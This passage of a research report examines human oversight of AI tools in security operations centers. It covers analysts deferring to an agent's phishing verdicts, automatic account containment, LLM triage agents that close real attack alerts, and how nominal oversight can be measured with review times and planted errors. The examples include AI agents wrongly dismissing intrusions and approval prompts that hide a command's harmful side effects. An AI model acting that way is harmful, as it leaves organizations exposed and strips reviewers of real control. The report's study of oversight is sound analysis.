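Analysts who reviewed only the emails that the agent judged malicious found an estimated 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Bono's sample. Under less favorable assumptions, the estimate falls to 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails that the agent cleared, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

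Suppose the agent has cleared 1,000 emails, ten of which are attacks. This 1% attack rate is assumed and does not come from the trial. The percentages from the Aware and control groups then give the following estimates of what a review would add.

| Review of the 1,000 cleared emails | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Review with the agent's verdict shown | about 5.4 | about 4.6 | about 139 |
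| Review without the verdict | about 8.3 | about 1.7 | about 346 |

Analysts who see the verdict agree with it too often, but they still catch more than half of the attacks that nobody would otherwise have found. Bono's argument therefore has to depend on the workload, which is 1,000 reviews and about 26 false alarms for each attack caught, and not on the claim that their review achieves almost nothing. When the verdict is hidden, analysts catch about three more attacks and raise about 208 more false alarms.

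Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much an attack costs. If, for illustration, reviewing an email takes one minute and resolving a false alarm takes another ten, a review with the verdict shown takes about 40 hours, or a little over seven hours per attack caught. Hiding the verdict adds about 35 hours, or roughly 12 hours for each additional attack caught. A stolen password can easily cost a company more than 12 hours of work would, but a SOC with a long backlog may not have the time.

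The result depends heavily on the attack rate. If only one of the 1,000 cleared emails were an attack, a review with the verdict shown would take about 74 hours per attack caught, and Bono's advice would look much better. But the rate could be higher than 1%. With the planted errors, the agent detected 80% of attacks, which Bono writes is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. If 12% of reported emails are malicious and the agent misses a fifth of them, about 27 of every 1,000 cleared emails are attacks. If no one reviewed the cleared emails, the SOC would miss all 27. Analysts would miss about 12 of them if they saw the verdict and about five if they didn't.

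Bono also writes that the productivity gain comes with no loss of protection. In the scenario where the agent detects 80% of attacks, analysts who reviewed only the emails it judged malicious found 70% of all attacks, while the control group found 79%. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the difference shrank to four percentage points and was not statistically significant. With 50 to 60 people in each group, though, a real loss of several points could easily go undetected. If nobody reviews the emails the agent clears, the SOC can't catch more than 80% of attacks in this scenario.

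Real reviewers might do worse than the table suggests. The planted errors were attacks that the agent had originally recognized. An attack that fools the agent may be better disguised and fool people too. Attacks also made up 20% of the control group's queue, and people would probably be less alert if only 1% of the emails were attacks.

A SOC could also ask analysts to record their own judgment before they see the agent's. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which delaying an AI system's output reduced over-reliance but risked making people rely on it too little. Bono didn't test this arrangement.

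The trial is still the best direct evidence on how a verdict affects security analysts, because Bono assigned people randomly and knew the right answers. Its main weakness is that the analysts were new to the agent, worked through one short queue and knew how often the agent was wrong. It didn't test analysts who had used the agent for a year or had just worked a night shift. Bono also excluded 13 responses with scores below 40%, though he reports that this didn't change the overall findings.

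### How over-reliance might grow

Practitioners can describe what happens over a longer period, although their accounts are less precise than experimental results. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC workers at 17 organizations about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 2026). The participants, all of whom had used LLMs, included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defenses by attacking them.

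The researchers asked participants to rate five risks: hallucinations (false or invented output), bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. In almost all of the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest rating. They mainly feared that an analyst would trust an LLM that had overlooked an attack. One chief information security officer described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

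Participants mostly blamed over-reliance on people rather than on the technology, and Thurner and colleagues sorted their explanations into seven causes.

| Cause | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust the suggestions more than senior colleagues do. |
| Familiarization | People who use the system constantly get worse at checking things themselves. |
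| Normalization | Trust grows, and people gradually stop questioning the output. |
| Time pressure | Analysts with too much work accept the output as a shortcut. |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less energy for critical thinking. |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation. |
| Identification | Analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI system. |

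Time pressure and exhaustion also make analysts more likely to neglect alerts. The same tired analyst might ignore an alert that has no automated verdict and accept the verdict on one that does. A SOC that adopts AI because its staff are overloaded may therefore be adopting it when they are least likely to check its verdicts.

In Bono's trial, analysts' pay depended partly on speed, and wrong verdicts came with plausible explanations, so time pressure and presentation may both have contributed to the missed attacks. The trial was too short to test familiarization or normalization. Analysts with less than a year of experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks, which differs from what the interviews suggested about expertise. Bono suspects that junior staff handle more phishing reports in their daily work. This result concerns detection overall rather than deference, but it suggests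 that practice with a particular task may matter more than seniority.

Thurner and colleagues recorded whether each claim came from a participant's experience or expectations, a distinction that matters a lot for over-reliance. A few participants admitted that they don't always verify an LLM's output, which is direct evidence that unchecked acceptance occurs. A SOC manager gave the most vivid account of how it spreads, describing people who get used to an LLM that works well until "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They then skip it again, and eventually the LLM makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The researchers classed this account as an expectation, along with one analyst's warning that a generation of analysts could become unable to work without LLMs.

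The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners worry about a gradual loss of scrutiny, but weak evidence that it has happened. The ratings may also be high partly because Thurner and colleagues introduced over-reliance as a risk and defined it for participants. They acknowledge that this could have made the listed risks seem more important. But people may be reluctant to admit in an interview that they skip checks, so the problem could be more common than the few admissions suggest.

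Most participants thought LLMs should err on the side of false positives and leave the final check to people, but Bono's results give some reason to doubt that this would work. Analysts in both groups he compared judged about half of the harmless emails chosen for wrong "malicious" verdicts to be malicious, so a human check would let many false positives through. A tool that raises more false alarms would also bring back the workload SOCs hoped to escape.

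Many participants wanted LLMs to give reasons and sources so that analysts could verify their output. One engineer had seen LLMs give sound reasoning for wrong answers, and warned that explanations can make people trust a mistake. Good design may help, but even with training it doesn't remove the problem entirely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes from a case study of Airbus and Boeing that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

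### Verdicts and drafts in daily work

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies what analysts do with an AI system's output on real cases. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for about 14 months and built an AI "companion" that investigates an alert and drafts a report. The study covers 108 tickets that six experienced analysts ran through the companion between late April and July 2026.

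The analysts reused at least part of the companion's text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%. These figures would have been much closer if the analysts had approved everything.

The analysts never overturned a benign verdict, however. The companion judged 38 alerts benign, 40 uncertain and 30 malicious. Analysts closed 26 of the uncertain alerts as benign and upgraded two to malicious. They also lowered eight of the malicious verdicts, seven of them to benign. These changes account for all 36 disagreements in the study.

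This resembles Bono's trial, where a reassuring verdict had the clearest effect on analysts. But here nobody knows whether any of the 38 benign verdicts was wrong. Most alerts are harmless, so the companion may have been right. Banstola and colleagues caution that the analysts had already seen its reasoning and so could not judge its accuracy independently. To check the verdicts, the SOC would need other analysts to investigate the same 38 alerts without seeing the companion's report.

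When the analysts disagreed, they often had information that the companion lacked. Fifteen of the uncertain alerts that they closed as benign came from a rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. These tunnels would be suspicious in many companies, but students at this university often set them up on their own devices. Such local knowledge is one of the best reasons to have a person review a verdict. A reviewer's agreement adds much less if she has no information beyond what the software has.

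The analysts cared a lot about being able to check the companion's evidence. At first it reported its search results as text, and the analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, the analysts used it on 105 tickets and reused at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them.

A screenshot shows that the evidence is real, but not that it supports the verdict. In one case, an alert linked to a page about a piece of malware only as background. The companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it had been on the computer in question. A screenshot of that page would have been authentic but irrelevant. The analyst closed the alert as benign, so human review worked in this case.

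Analysts also removed the companion's expressions of doubt from 26 of the reports they filed. They may have resolved the doubt themselves, but anyone who reads only the final report won't know that the case once looked uncertain.

Other analysts have used AI mainly to understand their data. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked what computer commands meant or how to write them, and in 22% they asked the model to write or edit text. They seldom asked it to make high-stakes decisions, and Singh and colleagues conclude that people kept control of those decisions.

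That conclusion may not apply to newer tools. The analysts had volunteered to try a chatbot with no access to the SOC's systems, so it could investigate an alert only if someone pasted in the evidence. Bono's Aware group, by contrast, saw a verdict beside every email without asking. The eSentire study shows what analysts chose to request, but not how they respond to a verdict already on the screen. Ndichu and colleagues also note that the study's usage figures don't measure the accuracy of investigations.

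An analyst can also defer to an AI system without asking for a verdict. Suppose she pastes in an unfamiliar command and asks what it does. If the model wrongly describes it as a routine software update, that mistake will probably lead her to judge the alert benign, even though she makes the decision herself. Summaries carry a similar risk, because an analyst can't weigh details they leave out. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that an LLM wrote without human help often omitted critical details or introduced errors.

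Hahn and colleagues spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and developed LLM tools together with its staff, who moved from skepticism to regular use. The analysts' trust may be well founded, because they helped test and correct the tools. It may also be the start of the normalization that Thurner and colleagues' participants feared. Adoption alone doesn't distinguish the two, so a SOC would have to check whether its analysts still catch a tool's errors after they have come to like it.

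Many analysts may not want to share decisions with software. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about who should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts favored either fully human or fully automated handling and showed little interest in anything in between. A survey of preferences can't establish which arrangement works best, but it suggests that a SOC may have trouble finding analysts who want to spend their shifts approving a machine's proposals.

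## From approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards

Some security software no longer waits for an analyst's approval, so people can only correct its mistakes after they happen. A playbook that still has an approval step lets an analyst stop a mistaken action beforehand.

### A playbook for a stolen account

Suppose the London and Madrid logins start a playbook for stolen accounts on a SOAR platform. The playbook might have six steps:

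1. The platform gathers context. It looks up whose account this is, who owns the Madrid address and what the account has done since the login.
2. It scores the evidence. In this invented example, a rented server adds 40 points and a newly registered authenticator app adds another 40. A known company VPN would subtract 60.
3. It asks for approval. The analyst on duty receives the score of 80, the evidence, and buttons to approve or reject.
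4. If the analyst approves, the platform disables the account and ends its open sessions.
5. It records the evidence, the action and the name of the person who approved it.
6. If the employee turns out to be innocent, an analyst restores the account and corrects the scoring.

Automating context gathering, scoring and record-keeping saves time and takes little control away from people. Removing the approval request takes away far more, because a person then makes their first decision about the case after the account is already locked.

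The Australian Signals Directorate describes playbooks as a combination of incident response plans and business continuity plans, which set out how an organization keeps working during a disruption. A playbook written by people who think only about intruders might lock the account that runs a hospital's pharmacy system. The directorate's guidance recommends a wider group, in which security staff identify which parts of the response to automate, engineers design the automation, developers work out how it could affect in-house products, and lawyers or compliance experts look for legal risks.

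The guidance is joint advice from several governments, and it takes a cautious view of automation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency presents the same documents to American organizations in *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, a SOAR platform will never replace human incident responders and usually doesn't suit an organization that lacks a well-established SIEM or an experienced security team.

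### How the approval step disappears

A SOC can keep an approval step in its written procedure and still stop using it for most cases.

One way to stop approving every action individually is to approve a whole class of actions in advance. After analysts have approved 200 requests to lock ordinary employees' accounts, a manager may let the platform lock such accounts without approval. A person has still made a decision, but without seeing the individual cases it will cover. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects laptops and servers, offers this kind of rule for malicious files. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a customer can require approval only for files in core folders, such as the Windows directory, and let the software deal with files elsewhere automatically.

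A timeout can have the same effect. Suppose the playbook locks the account if nobody answers within 15 minutes. If response times average 20 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, about 47% of requests will expire and the platform will lock the account without approval. If a busy week pushes the average to an hour, the share rises to 78%, although nobody has decided to stop requiring approval. In Defender, by contrast, a request to remove a file expires after seven days, and Microsoft treats it as rejected. This protects harmless files but leaves malicious ones in place when analysts fall behind.

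The playbook could also skip the request when the software is confident enough, for example at any score above 95. As in the earlier calculation, *p* is the probability that the alert is real and *D* is the cost of locking out an innocent employee. Let *d* be the extra loss that a real intruder causes while the request waits, and *c* the share of mistaken lockouts that the analyst would catch. If she never rejects a correct lockout, asking first has the lower expected cost when

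(1 − *p*) × *c* × *D* > *p* × *d*

Suppose she catches 80% of the mistakes. If *p* is 50%, asking first is worthwhile as long as an unnecessary lockout does at least 1.25 times as much harm as the delay. If *p* is 99%, the lockout has to do about 124 times as much harm. That might be true of the pharmacy account but probably not of a salesperson's. To estimate *p*, the SOC has to check how many of the accounts with a given score were really stolen, because a score of 95 is not a probability of 95%.

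Finally, a vendor can change the default from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards. Customers who never open the settings page then switch without deciding to.

### How Microsoft changed its default

When Defender for Endpoint raises an alert, it starts an automated investigation on the affected device. It examines files, running programs and other items, and labels each one malicious, suspicious or clean. It then prepares an action to remove or contain each malicious item. Originally, the default setting held each of these actions until a person approved it.

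Microsoft made full automation the default for organizations that began using the product on or after August 16, 2020. Earlier customers kept the approval requirement unless they changed it. In January 2021, a Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that customers who had opted into preview features would also move to full automation on February 16. They could change the setting back, and Microsoft did not alter settings that customers had made for particular groups of devices.

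The post gives several reasons. Microsoft had improved its detection accuracy and added an option to undo actions. It had also seen thousands of cases in which fully automated organizations contained a threat while others remained at high risk because their requests were waiting for approval. Organizations with full automation also had 40% more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than those with less automation.

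The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Customers chose their own settings, and those who chose full automation may have differed in size or in how often attackers targeted them. Full automation is also almost certain to produce more removals, because software that needs approval removes nothing when nobody answers the request. The figure doesn't show how much damage the extra removals prevented or how many harmless files the software removed. Microsoft repeats the figure in almost the same words in the product's documentation, probably based on the same data.

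Microsoft has switched on full automation in Defender for Business, its version for small businesses, and doesn't let customers configure it. These customers are also the least likely to have anyone to review the actions afterwards.

### What Defender does without approval

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption can take broader action than removing a malicious file, such as cutting off a person or a computer. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker is using, and restricts them. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) reported that the feature had reached Defender for Endpoint and was on by default. In May 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a further action, the isolation of compromised devices.

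Microsoft describes four main actions.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device |
| Isolate device (preview) | Blocks most of a compromised device's network traffic for a limited time, but keeps its connection to security services |
| Disable user | Suspends a compromised account |
| Contain user | Stops an account from being used on protected devices, without disabling the account itself |

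These actions go ahead even on devices the customer has set to "semi" automation, which makes the software wait for approval before it removes files, but not before it contains an attack. A security manager who selects "require approval for all folders" could easily but wrongly believe that nothing will happen on those devices until a person agrees. Microsoft explains that only "no automated response" excludes a group of devices, and advises against using it for more than a few.

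Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of at least 99% for containment, by which it means precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. It tests new detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually. At 99% precision, about ten of every 1,000 containments would still be mistakes. Microsoft calculates the figure from its own production data and incident classifications. A company with unusual software could see more mistakes than average. Precision also leaves out attacks on which Defender takes no action, so a detector could be 99% precise and still miss most attacks.

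Microsoft illustrates the gain in speed with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Two detection engines raised alerts. Microsoft Defender took 102 seconds to correlate them and choose a response, and had isolated the device within 128 seconds of the first detection. The analyst who picked up the case found the device already isolated.

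A person would have had about two minutes to notice the alert, understand it and approve the isolation. Few SOCs could count on that at every hour of the day. But the 128 seconds are counted from the alert, and the user opened the file at some point between 8:30 and 9:22, so the attacker may have had almost an hour on the device before the isolation. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have allowed the attacker to steal credentials and set up lasting access. That is plausible, but a single case reported by the vendor isn't enough to establish it.

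### Undoing a containment

Microsoft explains that an analyst can reverse an action by finding it in the History tab of Defender's Action center and choosing "Undo." It tells customers to release a device or account after they have dealt with the threat and finished investigating. In its documentation on automation levels, Microsoft writes that people can also use the History tab to view and "approve" actions the software has already taken on files in temporary folders. That may only be loose wording, but approving an action after it has been taken cannot prevent it.

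An analyst can only undo an automatic action if she recognizes it as one. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from the spring of 2025, which Marcio Enriquez recounted in a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organization. A user had entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Microsoft Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't know Defender was responsible, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the organization's security leadership.

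Defender had contained the threat, but the people reviewing its actions mistook them for the attack. Microsoft now labels such incidents "Attack Disruption" and puts a yellow banner on the incident page, which should make this mistake less likely.

Undoing an action also requires someone who still has a working account. CSO Online reports that, in a test network Enriquez built, Defender's automated actions disabled all 18 users' accounts, including the local domain administrator's. The test doesn't show how often this happens in real networks. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on, exclude particular users or devices where necessary, and reverse mistakes.

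Other software can also reverse a containment by accident. Microsoft warns about scripts that regularly make sure every current employee has an active account. During an attack, such a script could re-enable a stolen account just after Defender had disabled it.

### Why wrongly closed alerts are harder to find

Software can also close alerts without approval. Microsoft's *Configure advanced features* describes a Defender setting that resolves an alert if the automated investigation finds no threat or has dealt with everything malicious. The phishing agent in Bono's trial closes the reports it classifies as harmless.

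Wrongly closing an alert is likely to be harder to notice than wrongly disabling an account, though it seems milder because nobody loses access. An employee who is locked out by mistake will probably call the help desk within the hour, but she has no reason to call if the software wrongly closes an alert about her stolen account. Both mistakes are reversible in principle. Reopening an alert takes only a moment once an analyst knows which one was wrongly closed.

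This can also mislead a SOC about how well its software works. Suppose that in a month the software wrongly locks out ten employees and wrongly closes ten alerts about real intrusions. Nine of the employees complain, but only one of the intrusions is discovered. The SOC's records then show nine wrongful lockouts and one missed attack. A manager would naturally conclude that the software is too aggressive and raise the threshold for action, which would make it miss more attacks.

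The difference isn't absolute. If the software disables an account that runs a monthly backup, nobody may notice for weeks, and a missed attack becomes obvious, though too late, when it ends in ransomware. Account holders also uncover some missed attacks by noticing something odd, as happened twice at the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied. Still, complaints are a poor way to find wrongly closed alerts. To measure how often alerts are wrongly closed, researchers need cases in which they already know the right answer.

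### How often AI triage closes real attacks

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed logs from a simulated four-day attack and asked AI agents to triage 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were benign. For each alert, an agent searched the logs for further evidence, then dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. All the agents in the main comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so newer models might do better.

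The researchers first tested five common ways of organizing an agent's work. The simplest, in which the agent looked up a few things and gave a verdict, was the most successful but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Agents that searched for longer, took a majority vote among several investigations or reviewed their own conclusions missed more, up to 70.2%.

Agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned any. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong computer or the wrong hour. Asking an agent to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

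Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among several agents. The first plans the searches and proposes a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The third acts as a judge and can ask for more evidence. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or its investigation is sufficiently complete. When a search returns nothing and that result is inconclusive, AIDA records it as a gap.

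AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent about 230 alerts to analysts, 18.4% of the total, and only about 12 of those were benign.

The second and third agents mostly removed false alarms and probably did little to reduce the number of missed attacks. The judge overruled the first agent 31 times, each time to clear a harmless alert that the first agent wanted to escalate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone and the complete system each missed four. The improvement seems to come mainly from how the first agent gathers and interprets evidence.

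The test was also easier than it appears from the numbers. Two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A SOC that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means the agents rarely had to distinguish an attack from a harmless event that had set off the same rule. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20, an encouraging result from a small sample.

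Attack alerts made up 18% of the main test, far more than in many real queues. Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts, ten of which come from real attacks. If AIDA's error rates stayed the same, it would catch nine or ten of them and escalate about 1,170 benign alerts. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to review, but less than 1% of those would be real, and a long run of false alarms can cause alert fatigue.

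Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the effect of using a language model to filter alerts before analysts see them. The study simulated a large technology company's network. Software first combined weak signals into alerts, and a model then closed any alert it judged benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. Canale tested two of Google's Gemini models on the same two-day run.

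| | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Share of remaining alerts that were real | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Attack alerts closed, of 59 | – | 31 | 21 |
| Detected attacks lost, of 39 | – | 17 | 12 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack visible to them. An attack can set off several alerts, so closing one doesn't always hide it. Even so, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected no longer had any alert in the analysts' queue.

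This filter would look like a success to the analysts, because their queue would be much shorter and 88% of the alerts in it would be real, up from 57%. They could not tell from the queue that the filter had removed about a third or more of the detected attacks.

Canale also tried letting the smaller model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier software had not rated the risk very high. Lost attacks fell from 17 to 11, but false positives rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. Even with this limit, the model hid more than a quarter of the detected attacks.

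The two studies differ too much to compare their percentages directly, and both used simulated attacks. Both found that a language model left to close alerts tends to close too many real ones. They also suggest that the error rate depends heavily on how the SOC sets up the model, since AIDA and the agent that missed 40.4% of attacks used the same model. A buyer therefore learns little from knowing which model a product uses.

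### When acting without approval makes sense

Speed is the best argument for acting without prior approval. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that automated response can match the speed of attackers who use automation. In a fast attack, waiting for approval may spare an innocent employee an hour's inconvenience but let many more computers become infected.

Software is also more consistent than a tired analyst. It follows the same playbook at 3 a.m. as at noon, and when Canale repeated a triage run, the model gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, between them the five original methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, while the best single method escalated 134, because different methods missed different attacks. A SOC whose analysts work in different ways may have some of the same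 protection, and could lose it by giving every alert to one system.

The third argument, that people can reverse a mistake, works well for containment, because the affected person is likely to complain and an analyst can restore the account. But nobody complains when software wrongly closes an alert, and an analyst can't recover data that an intruder has already copied. The case for skipping approval is therefore strong when software briefly isolates an ordinary laptop, and much weaker when it closes an alert for good. Yet most of the analyst time that a SOC saves comes from closing alerts. In Bono's trial, most of the productivity gain came from not reading the emails that the agent had cleared.

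Experts disagree about which organizations should automate. The Australian Signals Directorate warns inexperienced teams against SOAR. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that automatic isolation matters most to organizations whose security teams lack resources, though he added that someone must tune it carefully. They may disagree less than it seems, because the two kinds of automation require different amounts of work from the customer. A SOAR customer has to design and maintain its own playbooks, which takes skilled staff, while Microsoft builds and tests the detectors behind attack disruption. A small company can therefore get a fast response that it couldn't have built itself. But Microsoft's engineers have decided how much evidence is enough to disable an account without knowing which of the company's accounts are essential.

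### How far adoption has gone

The change in Microsoft's defaults is well documented, but it doesn't show how many customers keep the new settings. The 2021 announcement by israelcohen compares customers at different levels of automation but doesn't give the share at each level. Microsoft writes that most security teams of QNET's size run Defender with attack disruption enabled, but gives no supporting figures.

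Vendors' statistics often measure the need for automation rather than its use. Microsoft estimates that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated, and uses that figure to promote an "agentic SOC," in which AI agents take over routine investigation and response. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show how many SOCs have given this work to agents, or how many of those let the agents act without approval.

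In the independent studies by Alahmadi, Singh, Banstola and their colleagues, people still made most of the important decisions, though the Alahmadi and Singh studies used data from 2024 or earlier. Software that acts without approval is now easy to buy and sometimes hard to avoid, but it is much less certain how many SOCs rely on it.

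## What makes human oversight nominal

A SOC that requires an analyst's approval may have no more control over its software than one that doesn't. If the analyst on duty approves every request without reading it, a playbook for a stolen account takes the same actions as it would without her, only a few minutes later. Nominal oversight can be hard to recognize because it often leaves the same records as effective oversight.

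### Five conditions for effective oversight

Suppose software has examined the London and Madrid logins and needs an analyst's approval to disable the account. Her review is a real check only if it meets five conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| She has the relevant evidence | The request shows a score of 80 but not who owns the Madrid address. |
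| She has enough time | Sixty other requests are waiting, and each expires after 15 minutes. |
| She has the skill to judge | She can't tell a company VPN from a rented server. |
| She has the authority to refuse | Only the IT director may reject a containment, and he is asleep. |
| Her decision can change the outcome | She rejects the request, but the platform disabled the account ten minutes ago. |

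Oversight is nominal when the review procedure is still in place but at least one condition fails badly enough that errors get through. This is a matter of degree. An analyst with five minutes per request may miss a few more mistakes than one with ten, while an analyst with two seconds will miss nearly all of them. Meeting one condition well rarely makes up for failing another. For example, extra time doesn't help an analyst who can't find out who owns the address.

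AI agents can easily leave a reviewer without the relevant evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) misusing or exposing people's files. In one of its examples, an agent asks permission to run an ordinary command that turns source code into a program. The project contains a malicious component, so the command also reads the developer's private login key and changes the computer's settings. The approval request shows only the harmless-looking command, so even a developer with plenty of time, skill and authority would probably approve it.

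Better design can sometimes fix this. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows what each command did and holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. A SOAR platform could similarly list every service that would stop working if it disabled an account.

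### Reviewers who are hard to classify

An analyst may approve every case because the software is almost always right. If it makes one mistake in 10,000 cases and she reviews 50 a day, she will see an error about once every 200 working days, so she could approve everything for months and be correct each time. Her oversight is effective if she would reject the error when it came, but no one can tell from her record of approvals whether she would.

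Another analyst rejects 30% of proposals at random. He looks independent, and he does stop 30% of the software's errors, but he also blocks 30% of its correct actions. A random number generator would do as well. What matters is how much more often a reviewer rejects wrong proposals than correct ones. Let *c* be the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects and *f* the share of correct ones. Then

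*c* − *f*

is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 both for someone who approves everything and for someone who rejects at random. Analysts in Bono's trial who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 54% of its wrong "not malicious" verdicts and 14% of its correct ones, a difference of 40 percentage points. Their review was far from perfect, but it wasn't nominal.

A third analyst works carefully but too late. Software wrongly closes an alert, an intruder copies the company's customer records, and she works out what happened a week later. Her review is nominal for that decision because it can't protect those customers, but it can be effective for later decisions if she has the authority to correct the software. Late review is a weak safeguard when harm is permanent. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack that Zhong and colleagues could classify by recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable.

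The last analyst never rejects anything, but her presence makes the system safer because engineers who expect her to find mistakes test their playbooks more carefully. If she could recognize and stop a bad action, her oversight is effective and she deserves some credit for the lack of errors. If she couldn't, the engineers are responding to a check that doesn't exist, and they may become less careful once they realize it.

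### Why approval rates prove little

Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Three very different reviewers can all approve 95% of them.

| Reviewer | Approved | Errors caught | Correct actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Careful but fallible | 950 | 40 | 10 |
| Approves 95% at random | about 950 | about 2.5 | about 47.5 |

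If *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, then

rejection rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Even a SOC that knows *e* cannot work out both *c* and *f* from the rejection rate alone. If *e* is 5%, a 5% rejection rate could come from a reviewer who catches every error and blocks nothing else (*c* = 1, *f* = 0), or from one who rejects 5% of errors and 5% of everything else (*c* = *f* = 0.05).

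An analyst's approval rate can still set an upper limit on the share of errors she catches. If independent checks show that 5% of proposals are wrong and she rejects only 1% of proposals, she catches at most a fifth of the errors. But a SOC can't calculate this limit unless it also knows how many of the proposals are wrong.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), a working draft on how banks should document their AI agents, proposes that a bank's claim about an agent's level of autonomy should fail if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance." Making the claim testable is a good idea, but the logs would have to contain more than the decisions.

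### Review time, override rates and planted errors

A log can record how long each review took. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't grow as an agent's actions become more complex. A review that takes only a second or two can be strong evidence of nominal oversight, since nobody can check the logs that quickly.

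A long review time doesn't prove that an analyst properly checked a request. The analyst may have left it open while doing something else, or studied a summary that omitted the important fact. A short review can also be adequate, since an expert may need only ten seconds for a familiar case. If managers reward long reviews, analysts can leave requests open without reading them.

The override rate is the share of the software's decisions that people reject or reverse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a falling rate could be a sign of growing acquiescence, but the software may also have improved. Suppose an analyst overrides 8% of decisions in January and 3% in June. The software's error rate may have fallen from 8% to 3% while she caught every error in both months, or it may have stayed at 8% and she now misses five of every eight errors. Finding out which happened requires an independent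 check of some of the decisions she approved.

Planted errors, like those in Bono's trial, measure *c* directly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend inserting invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval queue. For past cases, they suggest that reviewers first work out the right answer with ample time, then compare it with what people catch at their normal workload. If analysts catch 95% of planted errors on a quiet afternoon but 60% during a normal shift, they have the skill but probably not enough time.

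These tests can mislead too:

- **Small samples.** An analyst who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.
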